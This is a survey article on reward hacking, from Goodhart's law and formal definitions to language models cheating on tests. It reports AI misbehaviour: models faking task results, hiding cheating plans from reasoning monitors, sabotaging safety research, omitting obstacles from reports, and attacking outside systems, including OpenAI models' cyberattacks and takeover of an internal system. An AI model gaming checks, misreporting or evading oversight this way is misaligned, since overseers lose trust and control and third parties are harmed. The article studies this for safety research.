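LessWrong probably didn't play a large role in the original idea, because Garrabrant's taxonomy appeared 18 months after reward hacking was named by Amodei and colleagues, whose section on it cited an economist and no forum posts. Lehman and colleagues, who collected the evolutionary anecdotes, also cited Goodhart and Campbell. Gao and colleagues traced the modern wording of Goodhart's law to Hoskin, and its main ideas to Campbell and Goodhart. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) still cites Goodhart himself, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses Goodhart and Strathern to explain why AI benchmarks stop measuring ability once developers train for them.

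Much of the taxonomy was familiar to statisticians under other names. Garrabrant listed regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse as instances of the regressional type, and overfitting as an instance of the extremal type. The gold-model experiment's set-up, curves and successful prediction don't depend on the taxonomy.

Without the taxonomy, Gao and colleagues would have needed another explanation for what α and β mean. They devoted a section to the four types, and the argument that regressional failure can't explain a falling score depends on distinguishing those types. Kwa and colleagues then generalised a consequence of that section's formula. The ideas passed from a forum post through a comment thread to two machine learning papers. Each step acknowledges the one before, except that the comment thread's influence shows mainly in the list of authors.

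The influence of quantilizers is even easier to trace. Everitt and colleagues adapted Taylor's method in their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, where the agent picks at random among states with high observed rewards. Taylor worked at MIRI and published the method as a workshop paper, so this is more evidence of the influence of the community around LessWrong than of the forum itself.

The personal links suggest further influence that citations wouldn't show. Paul Christiano had posted on LessWrong for years before co-writing the 2016 paper, and Taylor gave feedback on it. Gao and colleagues use "goodharting" as an ordinary word, as people on the forum do. None of this shows that anyone learned the law there, but regular readers very likely came across it.

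Many later researchers have used or cited the taxonomy. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, mapped DeepMind's categories onto it. Two reinforcement learning papers from October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* and *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, list it in their references. Many papers, however, cite it only for a general point. Aouad and colleagues, for example, cite it for the idea that optimising a metric makes it less useful, which Strathern had already put in one sentence.

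*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a second paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), also cites Yudkowsky, for the concern that an AI could cause a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing the wrong goal. It credits his work from 2008 and later work by Stephen Omohundro and Stuart Russell. That concern is older and broader than reward hacking, and the forum's influence on it is the easiest to see. The community's best-documented contributions on reward hacking itself are a partial remedy and an account of why proxies fail. Researchers took up both after the 2016 paper had named the problem.

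## The 2022 formal definition of reward hacking

By 2022, researchers had named reward hacking, collected many cases and classified its causes, but they had no agreed test of whether a particular proxy reward could be hacked. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proposed a test that compares the proxy reward the agent learns from with the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The test checks whether a change in the agent's behavior can ever increase one reward while decreasing the other.

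An agent's return varies between attempts, because both the agent and its surroundings may behave randomly. The definition therefore uses the expected return J(π), the average return of a policy π. Two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is hackable on a set of policies if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. A switch that changes only one return does not make the pair hackable.

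The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 point for each clean room.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return, kitchen worth 2 | True return, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

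The pair is unhackable if the kitchen is worth 2 but hackable if it is worth 3, because a robot that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms then gains a point on the proxy while the owner loses half a point.

Leaving details out of a proxy can also be safe or unsafe. If the owner values all three rooms equally, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the omitted details together must matter less than any single detail the designer keeps.

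Skalse and colleagues open their paper with three cases: the boat that circled for points, the evolved circuit that became a radio, and universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective. The last case, from a 2001 newspaper report, involves no AI. The term varied between versions of the paper. The workshop version, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, uses "gaming" and "ungameable" throughout. The conference's online listing has "gaming" in the title and "hacking" in the abstract, while the paper itself has "hacking" in both. DeepMind researchers had reserved "reward gaming" for cases without tampering, but Skalse and colleagues considered that distinction imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too.

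### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an "open set", roughly a policy together with every slight variation in its action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, contains one. Over any such set, an unhackable pair must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, which makes the result sound even stronger than it is.)

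Allowing random behavior can make a pair of reward functions hackable, as in the house robot example. When cleaning the kitchen is worth 2, it ties with cleaning the attic on the proxy, and the tie is harmless. But if the robot cleans the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing, its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.8. Switching to the attic raises the proxy return to 1 and lowers the true return to 1, so the pair is hackable.

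The general argument relies on the fact that return is linear in how often the agent does each thing:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a)

Here R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s,a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each policy is like a point on a map whose coordinates are these visit frequencies, and each reward function is like a flat slope above the map, with one uphill direction. If two slopes have different uphill directions, some step goes up one and down the other, and an open set of policies always has room for a small step. Such a step is impossible only if both slopes rise in exactly the same direction, in which case the two reward functions rank every policy the same way.

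Skalse and colleagues proved that a designer can't avoid the problem by considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets of policies contain open sets.

The theorem is consistent with the 1999 reward-shaping result that a potential-based bonus keeps the ranking of policies. The rewards with and without such a bonus therefore form an unhackable pair. The bicycle's bonus made circling score higher than riding to the goal, so adding it produced a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues describe unhackability as a relaxed version of keeping the ranking, because it also allows a tie to become a preference or a preference to become a tie. Their theorem shows that this relaxation gives a designer nothing useful when all stochastic policies are considered.

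### What survives for finite sets

Unhackability is less restrictive for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. For any such set, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently. Their proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, and the reward function at that point is the required proxy.

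The proof has a small gap, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and a proxy that ties them is trivial.

A "simplification" is a stricter kind of safe proxy. It may turn preferences into ties, but it may not reverse a preference or split a tie. One point per room is a simplification of the owner's values when the kitchen is worth 2. If the kitchen were worth 2.5, the owner would be indifferent between the kitchen and the other two rooms together, but the proxy would still rank the two rooms higher. The proxy and the owner's values would still be an unhackable pair, but the proxy would no longer be a simplification.

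A finite set of policies always has a non-trivial simplification if no two of them have the same true return, but there may be few to choose from. In one environment with two states and two actions, the four deterministic policies can be ranked in 24 ways, and reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. For each of the 12, a designer can give the same return to the policies in only two of the six possible pairs, and only one pair at a time.

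These results show that safe proxies exist, but a designer needs to know a lot about the true ranking to find one. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values. They thought rewards learned from human feedback were almost certainly hackable too, and advised developers to train in a controlled setting and check the resulting policy before using it.

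### Larger networks and sudden drops

A proxy reward is hackable if a harmful switch between policies exists, even if training would never find it. Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how often training does find such switches in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Jacob Steinhardt also co-wrote the 2016 safety paper.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave one part of the goal too little weight. Others measured a different quantity from the intended one, and one measured traffic speed only near a junction. They trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies, the largest 100 to 10,000 times bigger than the smallest, then scored the networks on the true reward.

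Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues called this sudden drop a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Smaller neural networks slowed the other cars slightly so that one could merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the merging car on the ramp and never let it merge. As an invented example, suppose 19 cars travel at 28 metres per second while one merges at 20, for an average of 27.6. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

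True reward fell with larger networks, and also when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, let it control a car more precisely or gave it better information about infections. The sudden drops are the more worrying result, because they would have been hard to predict from tests on a smaller network. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of their detectors did poorly on at least one task.

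The other four proxies did no such damage. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored more points in the game, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting.)

### A correlation that breaks down

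Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was "arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as much as the reverse. They pointed out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but the mere existence of a policy that would can make the dishwashing reward hackable.

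Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that hardly any realistic proxy could count as unhackable under the 2022 definition. They also thought a definition should exclude rewards that were never plausible proxies. If somebody rewards an agent for the exact opposite of what they want, the result will be terrible, but few people would call it hacking.

The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. For example, speed is a reasonable proxy among human drivers because higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks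 down when a policy optimised for speed stops on a ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

This definition leads to a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visit frequencies differ from the base policy's. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root term is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain.

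Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised agents for moving far from the base policy's visit frequencies. Language model developers usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. That can fail in longer tasks because small changes in action can add up. For example, a slightly smaller insulin dose at each step can eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They tested the penalty in five environments, including the tomato-watering grid and a chatbot trained on a learned reward. The scores below are true rewards, so higher is better. The traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

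| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty did better than the base policy, though only slightly for the pandemic and the chatbot. These results use the best penalty strength for each task, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked using the true reward. A designer without access to the true reward would have to rely on the theory's suggested strength or on trial and error. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger reward model, which the researchers didn't train on because they had found that it could be hacked too.

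The weakness of this definition is that it depends on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that speed correlates positively with the true reward under ordinary driving, but Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in their version of the task, measured on the behaviour of the agents they trained. With some base policies, the definition also misses obvious cheating. Suppose the base policy for the office robot is to do nothing. A robot that cleans up the day's ten ordinary messes and then tips over bins all afternoon isn't hacking by this definition if it still leaves the office cleaner than doing nothing would.

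Another difficulty, in the insulin task, is deciding which reward is the true one. Pan and colleagues took the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so about 4,200 extra units would cancel the saving from one avoided visit. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Many doctors would call that result a success. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and based the proxy on the cost of insulin. The choice makes no difference under the 2022 definition, because a hackable pair of rewards remains hackable when the true reward and the proxy are swapped.

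### Definitions since 2025

Later researchers have mostly kept the contrast between a proxy and a true reward but changed what counts as evidence of hacking. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define hacking by a threshold. In best-of-n sampling, for example, it begins when sampling more answers lowers the true reward while still raising the proxy reward. They prove that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This helps explain the single peak that Gao and colleagues had measured, and makes the best n easier to search for. The theorem allows the true reward to rise throughout, so hacking need not occur, although the theorem's title describes it as inevitable.

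Some researchers still use the 2022 definition but apply it to a much smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it the canonical definition and applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for a repaired reward. This is similar to Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison with a base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead builds on the correlation between proxy and true rewards, and trains an agent against a set of rewards sufficiently correlated with the true one.

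*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has a simpler definition, in which hacking occurs if the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for at least one action in one state. Taken literally, this is too broad. In a task of fixed length, a proxy that adds 100 to every true reward would meet the definition, although it ranks policies the same way as the true reward and gives the agent nothing to exploit.

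An error in a reward can also do harm without giving a bad answer the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors by their effect on training. If a bad answer scores above the model's current average but below the best answer, training may stall near the bad answer for a while. The proxy and true rewards may still agree on the best answer, so a definition based only on the end of optimisation would miss the problem.

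*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses a 1991 economic model of employees with several duties. It proves that, under five assumptions, any optimised agent puts too little effort into aspects of quality that nobody evaluates. This extends the term "reward hacking" to cover such neglect even when the agent finds no loophole.

Other work extends the idea beyond rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers agents that plan using a learned model of their environment, and calls the model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the reverse of their true order. The 2022 theorem is a special case of the paper's more general one. But the reassuring result for finite sets does not carry over, since even a short list of policies may leave no safe model that is both useful and different from the real environment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*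 (2026) uses a single formal framework for optimising a model's weights, its prompts and the selection of its outputs.

None of these definitions distinguishes minor harm from disaster. Marklund and colleagues proposed a scale with two reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the "orthogonal value" is what they would get from a world that had nothing to do with their preferences. In a computer game where someone has spent years building a city, the orthogonal value might be that of a random jumble of blocks. An agent's performance is catastrophic to degree η if it lowers the value from the baseline by at least a fraction η of the distance to the orthogonal value. In one of their grid examples, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot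 that knocks over a vase also brings the value below the baseline, but only slightly.

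## Language models that cheat on tests and the second meaning of reward hacking

Most of the formal definitions start from a proxy reward. In its newer sense, "reward hacking" means that a trained language model cheats on a task, and people can use the term this way without knowing how training rewarded the model.

People first applied the term to language models when discussing reward models. Suppose the people who compare answers slightly prefer those that agree with them. The reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the language model then learns to flatter. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, lists this flattery, known as sycophancy, alongside the boat that circled for points. In both cases, training rewarded something the developers did not want to reward.

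In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, summarizes OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and this reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often, and the pattern spread when OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their answers.

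Long answers can also earn scores they don't deserve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, corrects for this on HealthBench, a test that grades medical answers against a list of criteria. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The ranking of two of its models depends on the size of this penalty, which OpenAI chose. Without it, the older GPT-5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9. With it, Astra wins by 58.3 to 56.5, because its answers average 1,760 characters and GPT-5.5's average 2,313.

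### Tests as graders

Programming seemed to offer a more reliable reward than human opinion, because a developer can run a model's code against a set of tests and reward whatever passes. GenProg, the program-repair system that returned an empty list, had already shown the weakness of this method. Unlike GenProg, a language model may be able to read the tests, work out what they check and sometimes change them.

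A model that cheats may also write down its plan. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of models in training. In several, the model considers ways to make a check succeed without doing the work, and one extract ends with "Let's hack". Robert Feldt had to work backwards from suspiciously good scores to find out how his aircraft-braking programs cheated, but here the engineers could read the plan. Baker and colleagues also found that if a monitor reads the reasoning and lowers the reward for any plan to cheat, the model may learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating.

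The evaluation organisation METR applied the term to finished models. Its June 2025 post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, described systems that try to "cheat" on its tasks and get "impossibly high scores". OpenAI's o1-preview had to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failures, it pretended to fine-tune a model by making the script copy an existing one and alter it slightly.

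An outside tester can show that a model cheats, but showing where the habit came from is harder. METR addressed the distinction in a footnote, which a reader quoted in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. The post's author welcomed the clarification but thought METR's results didn't fully support its claim about the cause, since a flawed training reward was one of several plausible explanations.

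Cheating has since become a practical problem for testers. According to Rogero, METR wrote in a report covering February and March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR did not consider the resulting scores a robust measure of what the model could do.

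Some counts depend on what the tester considers cheating. The coding company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a benchmark of programming problems. The auditor classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as cases where the model found a known solution instead of working one out. Doing this defeats the purpose of a benchmark, which is to measure whether the model can solve the problem, but a programmer who did it at work would probably be praised for saving time.

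The evidence on whether more capable language models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. A third study, of longer coding projects, found that more capable models cheated less. A more capable model can find more loopholes, but it needs them less because it can do more of the tasks honestly.

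### What else a cheating model learns

Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, connected training with later behaviour. The researchers examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks because cheating earned reward during reinforcement learning (RL). One cheat made the model's answer count as correct whatever the tests compared it with.

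The models' behaviour also got worse in ways unrelated to passing tests. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked the model only by talking to it could have concluded that the problem was gone.

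The researchers had more success with a method called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. A model that cheats after being told it may do so is following instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobedience. Researchers have only a limited understanding of why the method works, and a 2026 study found gaps in it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended it as one defence among several.

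If that explanation is right, the wider misbehaviour depended on both the cheating and whether the model had permission to cheat. A definition based only on the gap between a proxy score and a true score would not distinguish cheating with permission from cheating without it.

### Two failures with one name

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two behaviors that people had been calling "reward hacking". In "misspecified-reward exploitation", a model earns a high training reward through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task given in its prompt.

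| | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| What serves as the proxy | The reward function used in training | A measure the model knows about, such as a set of tests |
| Whose intention the model defeats | The developer's | The user's |
| Did training optimise the model for this proxy? | Yes | Not necessarily |

A model's behaviour alone isn't enough to diagnose misspecified-reward exploitation, which also depends on the reward function used in training and on what the developers wanted. Task gaming, however, is visible in a single answer. For example, one training dataset of reward hacks includes a request for a haiku, to be scored on its syllables and its number of nature words. The sample answer repeats "tree" five times in the first line, lists skies, rivers and mountains in the second, and repeats "leaf" five times in the third. It has the correct five-seven-five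 syllable pattern, and all 14 of its words are nature words.

Cheating on a task and exploiting a flawed reward often occur together. In the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, training rewarded cheating on the task. But a model can also exploit a flawed reward without cheating on any task, as models that learned to flatter did, and as ChatGPT did when it talked about goblins. A more worrying example is a model that disguises its reasoning to satisfy a monitor in training.

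Task gaming can also arise without a flawed reward. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers trained a model using labels that were always right about which outcomes were good, but the model still became more inclined to write code tailored to incorrect tests. Other researchers induced cheating by training models on documents about reward hacking. The post's author also mentions speculation that training with a perfectly good reward taught leading models persistence, which turned into cheating when they got stuck.

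The right fix depends on why a model cheats. If a flawed reward caused the cheating, the developer can make the training tasks harder to exploit. If the cheating had another cause, better tasks may not help much. The post suggests also working on the model's character, so that it cares less about appearing successful and is more willing to admit failure.

A 2025 study by Palisade Research shows how easily the two meanings blend. The researchers found that some language models cheat at chess, and called this specification gaming. They introduced the term with examples of flawed training rewards, but their own experiments concerned a goal given in the prompt, and they didn't train a model or analyse how anyone else had trained one. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* raises the concern that a reader could easily take the result as a finding about the models' training, though it doesn't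 accuse the researchers of a mistake.

The chess study is good evidence of task gaming, provided the person who asked for a win wanted a fair game. It is very weak evidence about training, because the models could have learned to cheat from a flawed reward or from an excellent one that taught them never to give up. The 2020 definition of specification gaming fits the behaviour either way, since a "specification" can be a reward function or a sentence in a prompt. This probably helped people apply the older term to language models so readily.

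The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a training reward. Rogero uses it far more broadly, even for systems that don't learn by reinforcement. In a 2018 study, an image classifier meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking because one measure was used as a proxy for another. The post's author considers it unhelpful to imagine an implicit reward behind every kind of training. Krakovna's term "specification gaming" was meant for any learning method, so it already covers the classifier, and there is little need to broaden the meaning of "reward".

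The author also thinks the two failures carry different risks, and calls task gaming by itself more of a nuisance than an immediate threat, except when AI systems do safety research. Suppose an AI doing this research finds a change that improves another model's safety scores, but also finds signs that the model now notices more often when it is being tested. The AI could leave out the second finding and report a success, which would be much harder to spot than a faked result.

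"Nuisance" looks too mild after July 2026, when OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on several victims, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero writes that the models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. For more than two months before that, models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It fixed the vulnerabilities and continued the training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate. Both meanings of "reward hacking" applied, because the models were cheating on their tasks while training reinforced whatever worked.

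### A model that seeks reward for its own sake

The distinction is hardest to maintain for a model that pursues reward itself. If such a model infers during training how its answers will be graded, getting a high grade becomes its task. It may flatter the grader because that is easier than giving a good answer. Flattery exploits a flawed training reward, but it also cheats on the task as the model understands it.

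A commenter on the post argued that if the task doesn't have to appear in the prompt, a model that is fully aware of its situation and hacks its reward is always gaming a task. Alex Turner doubts that ordinary training produces reward-seeking models, and the commenter gave this argument as a reason to take them more seriously than he does. The post's author accepted that the two failures are nearly the same in such a model, but knew of no case of one. Using a single term for both would therefore rest on an assumption that isn't true of current models.

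The strongest evidence against that position comes from the experiment in which OpenAI, working with Apollo Research, set a grader's preferences against those of users and developers. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on, as one would expect if training were producing a reward-seeker. However, the researchers had given the model its beliefs about the grader, and a model could learn to defer to graders without valuing reward for its own sake.

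### What the developers measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish safety documents for their models, but they count different things, so nobody can use their figures to rank the companies.

OpenAI treats reward hacking as one of several categories of misbehaviour. For the GPT-6 Astra card, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and an AI monitor labelled the model's behaviour. The monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62 percent of tasks for Astra and 19.46 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and reward hacking was among the categories that fell. The monitor judges the model's reasoning and behaviour on a task and doesn't need information about the reward used in training, so "reward hacking" has its newer meaning here, the one METR used.

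Another OpenAI test uses the kind of trip wire that the 2016 paper proposed. OpenAI took very hard hacking challenges and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby equipment that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4 percent of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the challenges without cheating.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Much of the misbehaviour therefore depended on a gap in the instructions. However, Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

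OpenAI has separate terms for that kind of suspicion and for acting on it. "Metagaming" is reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat the answer, and "oversight gaming" is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show. A model games oversight if it behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, even though the testers get the result they hoped for. No earlier definition of reward hacking fits this case well. The closest precedent is Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which played dead in his tests.

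OpenAI measures metagaming by having another model read the written reasoning of the model being tested, so the measurement can miss a suspicion that the tested model never writes down. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps the section on metagaming and also has one called "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

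Anthropic named reward hacking as a specific risk in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which includes a test called "Impossible Tasks". If a task really is impossible, any apparent success is suspect, so testers don't have to debate which solutions the designer would have accepted. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a note on reward hacking with its tests of how well the model works on its own. Cheating also matters there because it can make a model look more capable than it is.

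For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. It found strong enough signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The behaviour is close to OpenAI's oversight gaming, but Anthropic's method of detecting it doesn't rely on what the model writes. cheema objects that the model card says little about how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether the other safety results make the model look safer than it is.

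Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers misalignment alongside more established risk areas, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and calls the company's approach to it exploratory. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses specific scenarios in which misalignment could cause significant or severe harm. By that standard, a model that fakes a test result matters only if serious harm could follow. This focus on harm is closer to Bostrom's worry about powerful systems with the wrong goal than to the boat race, which harmed nobody.
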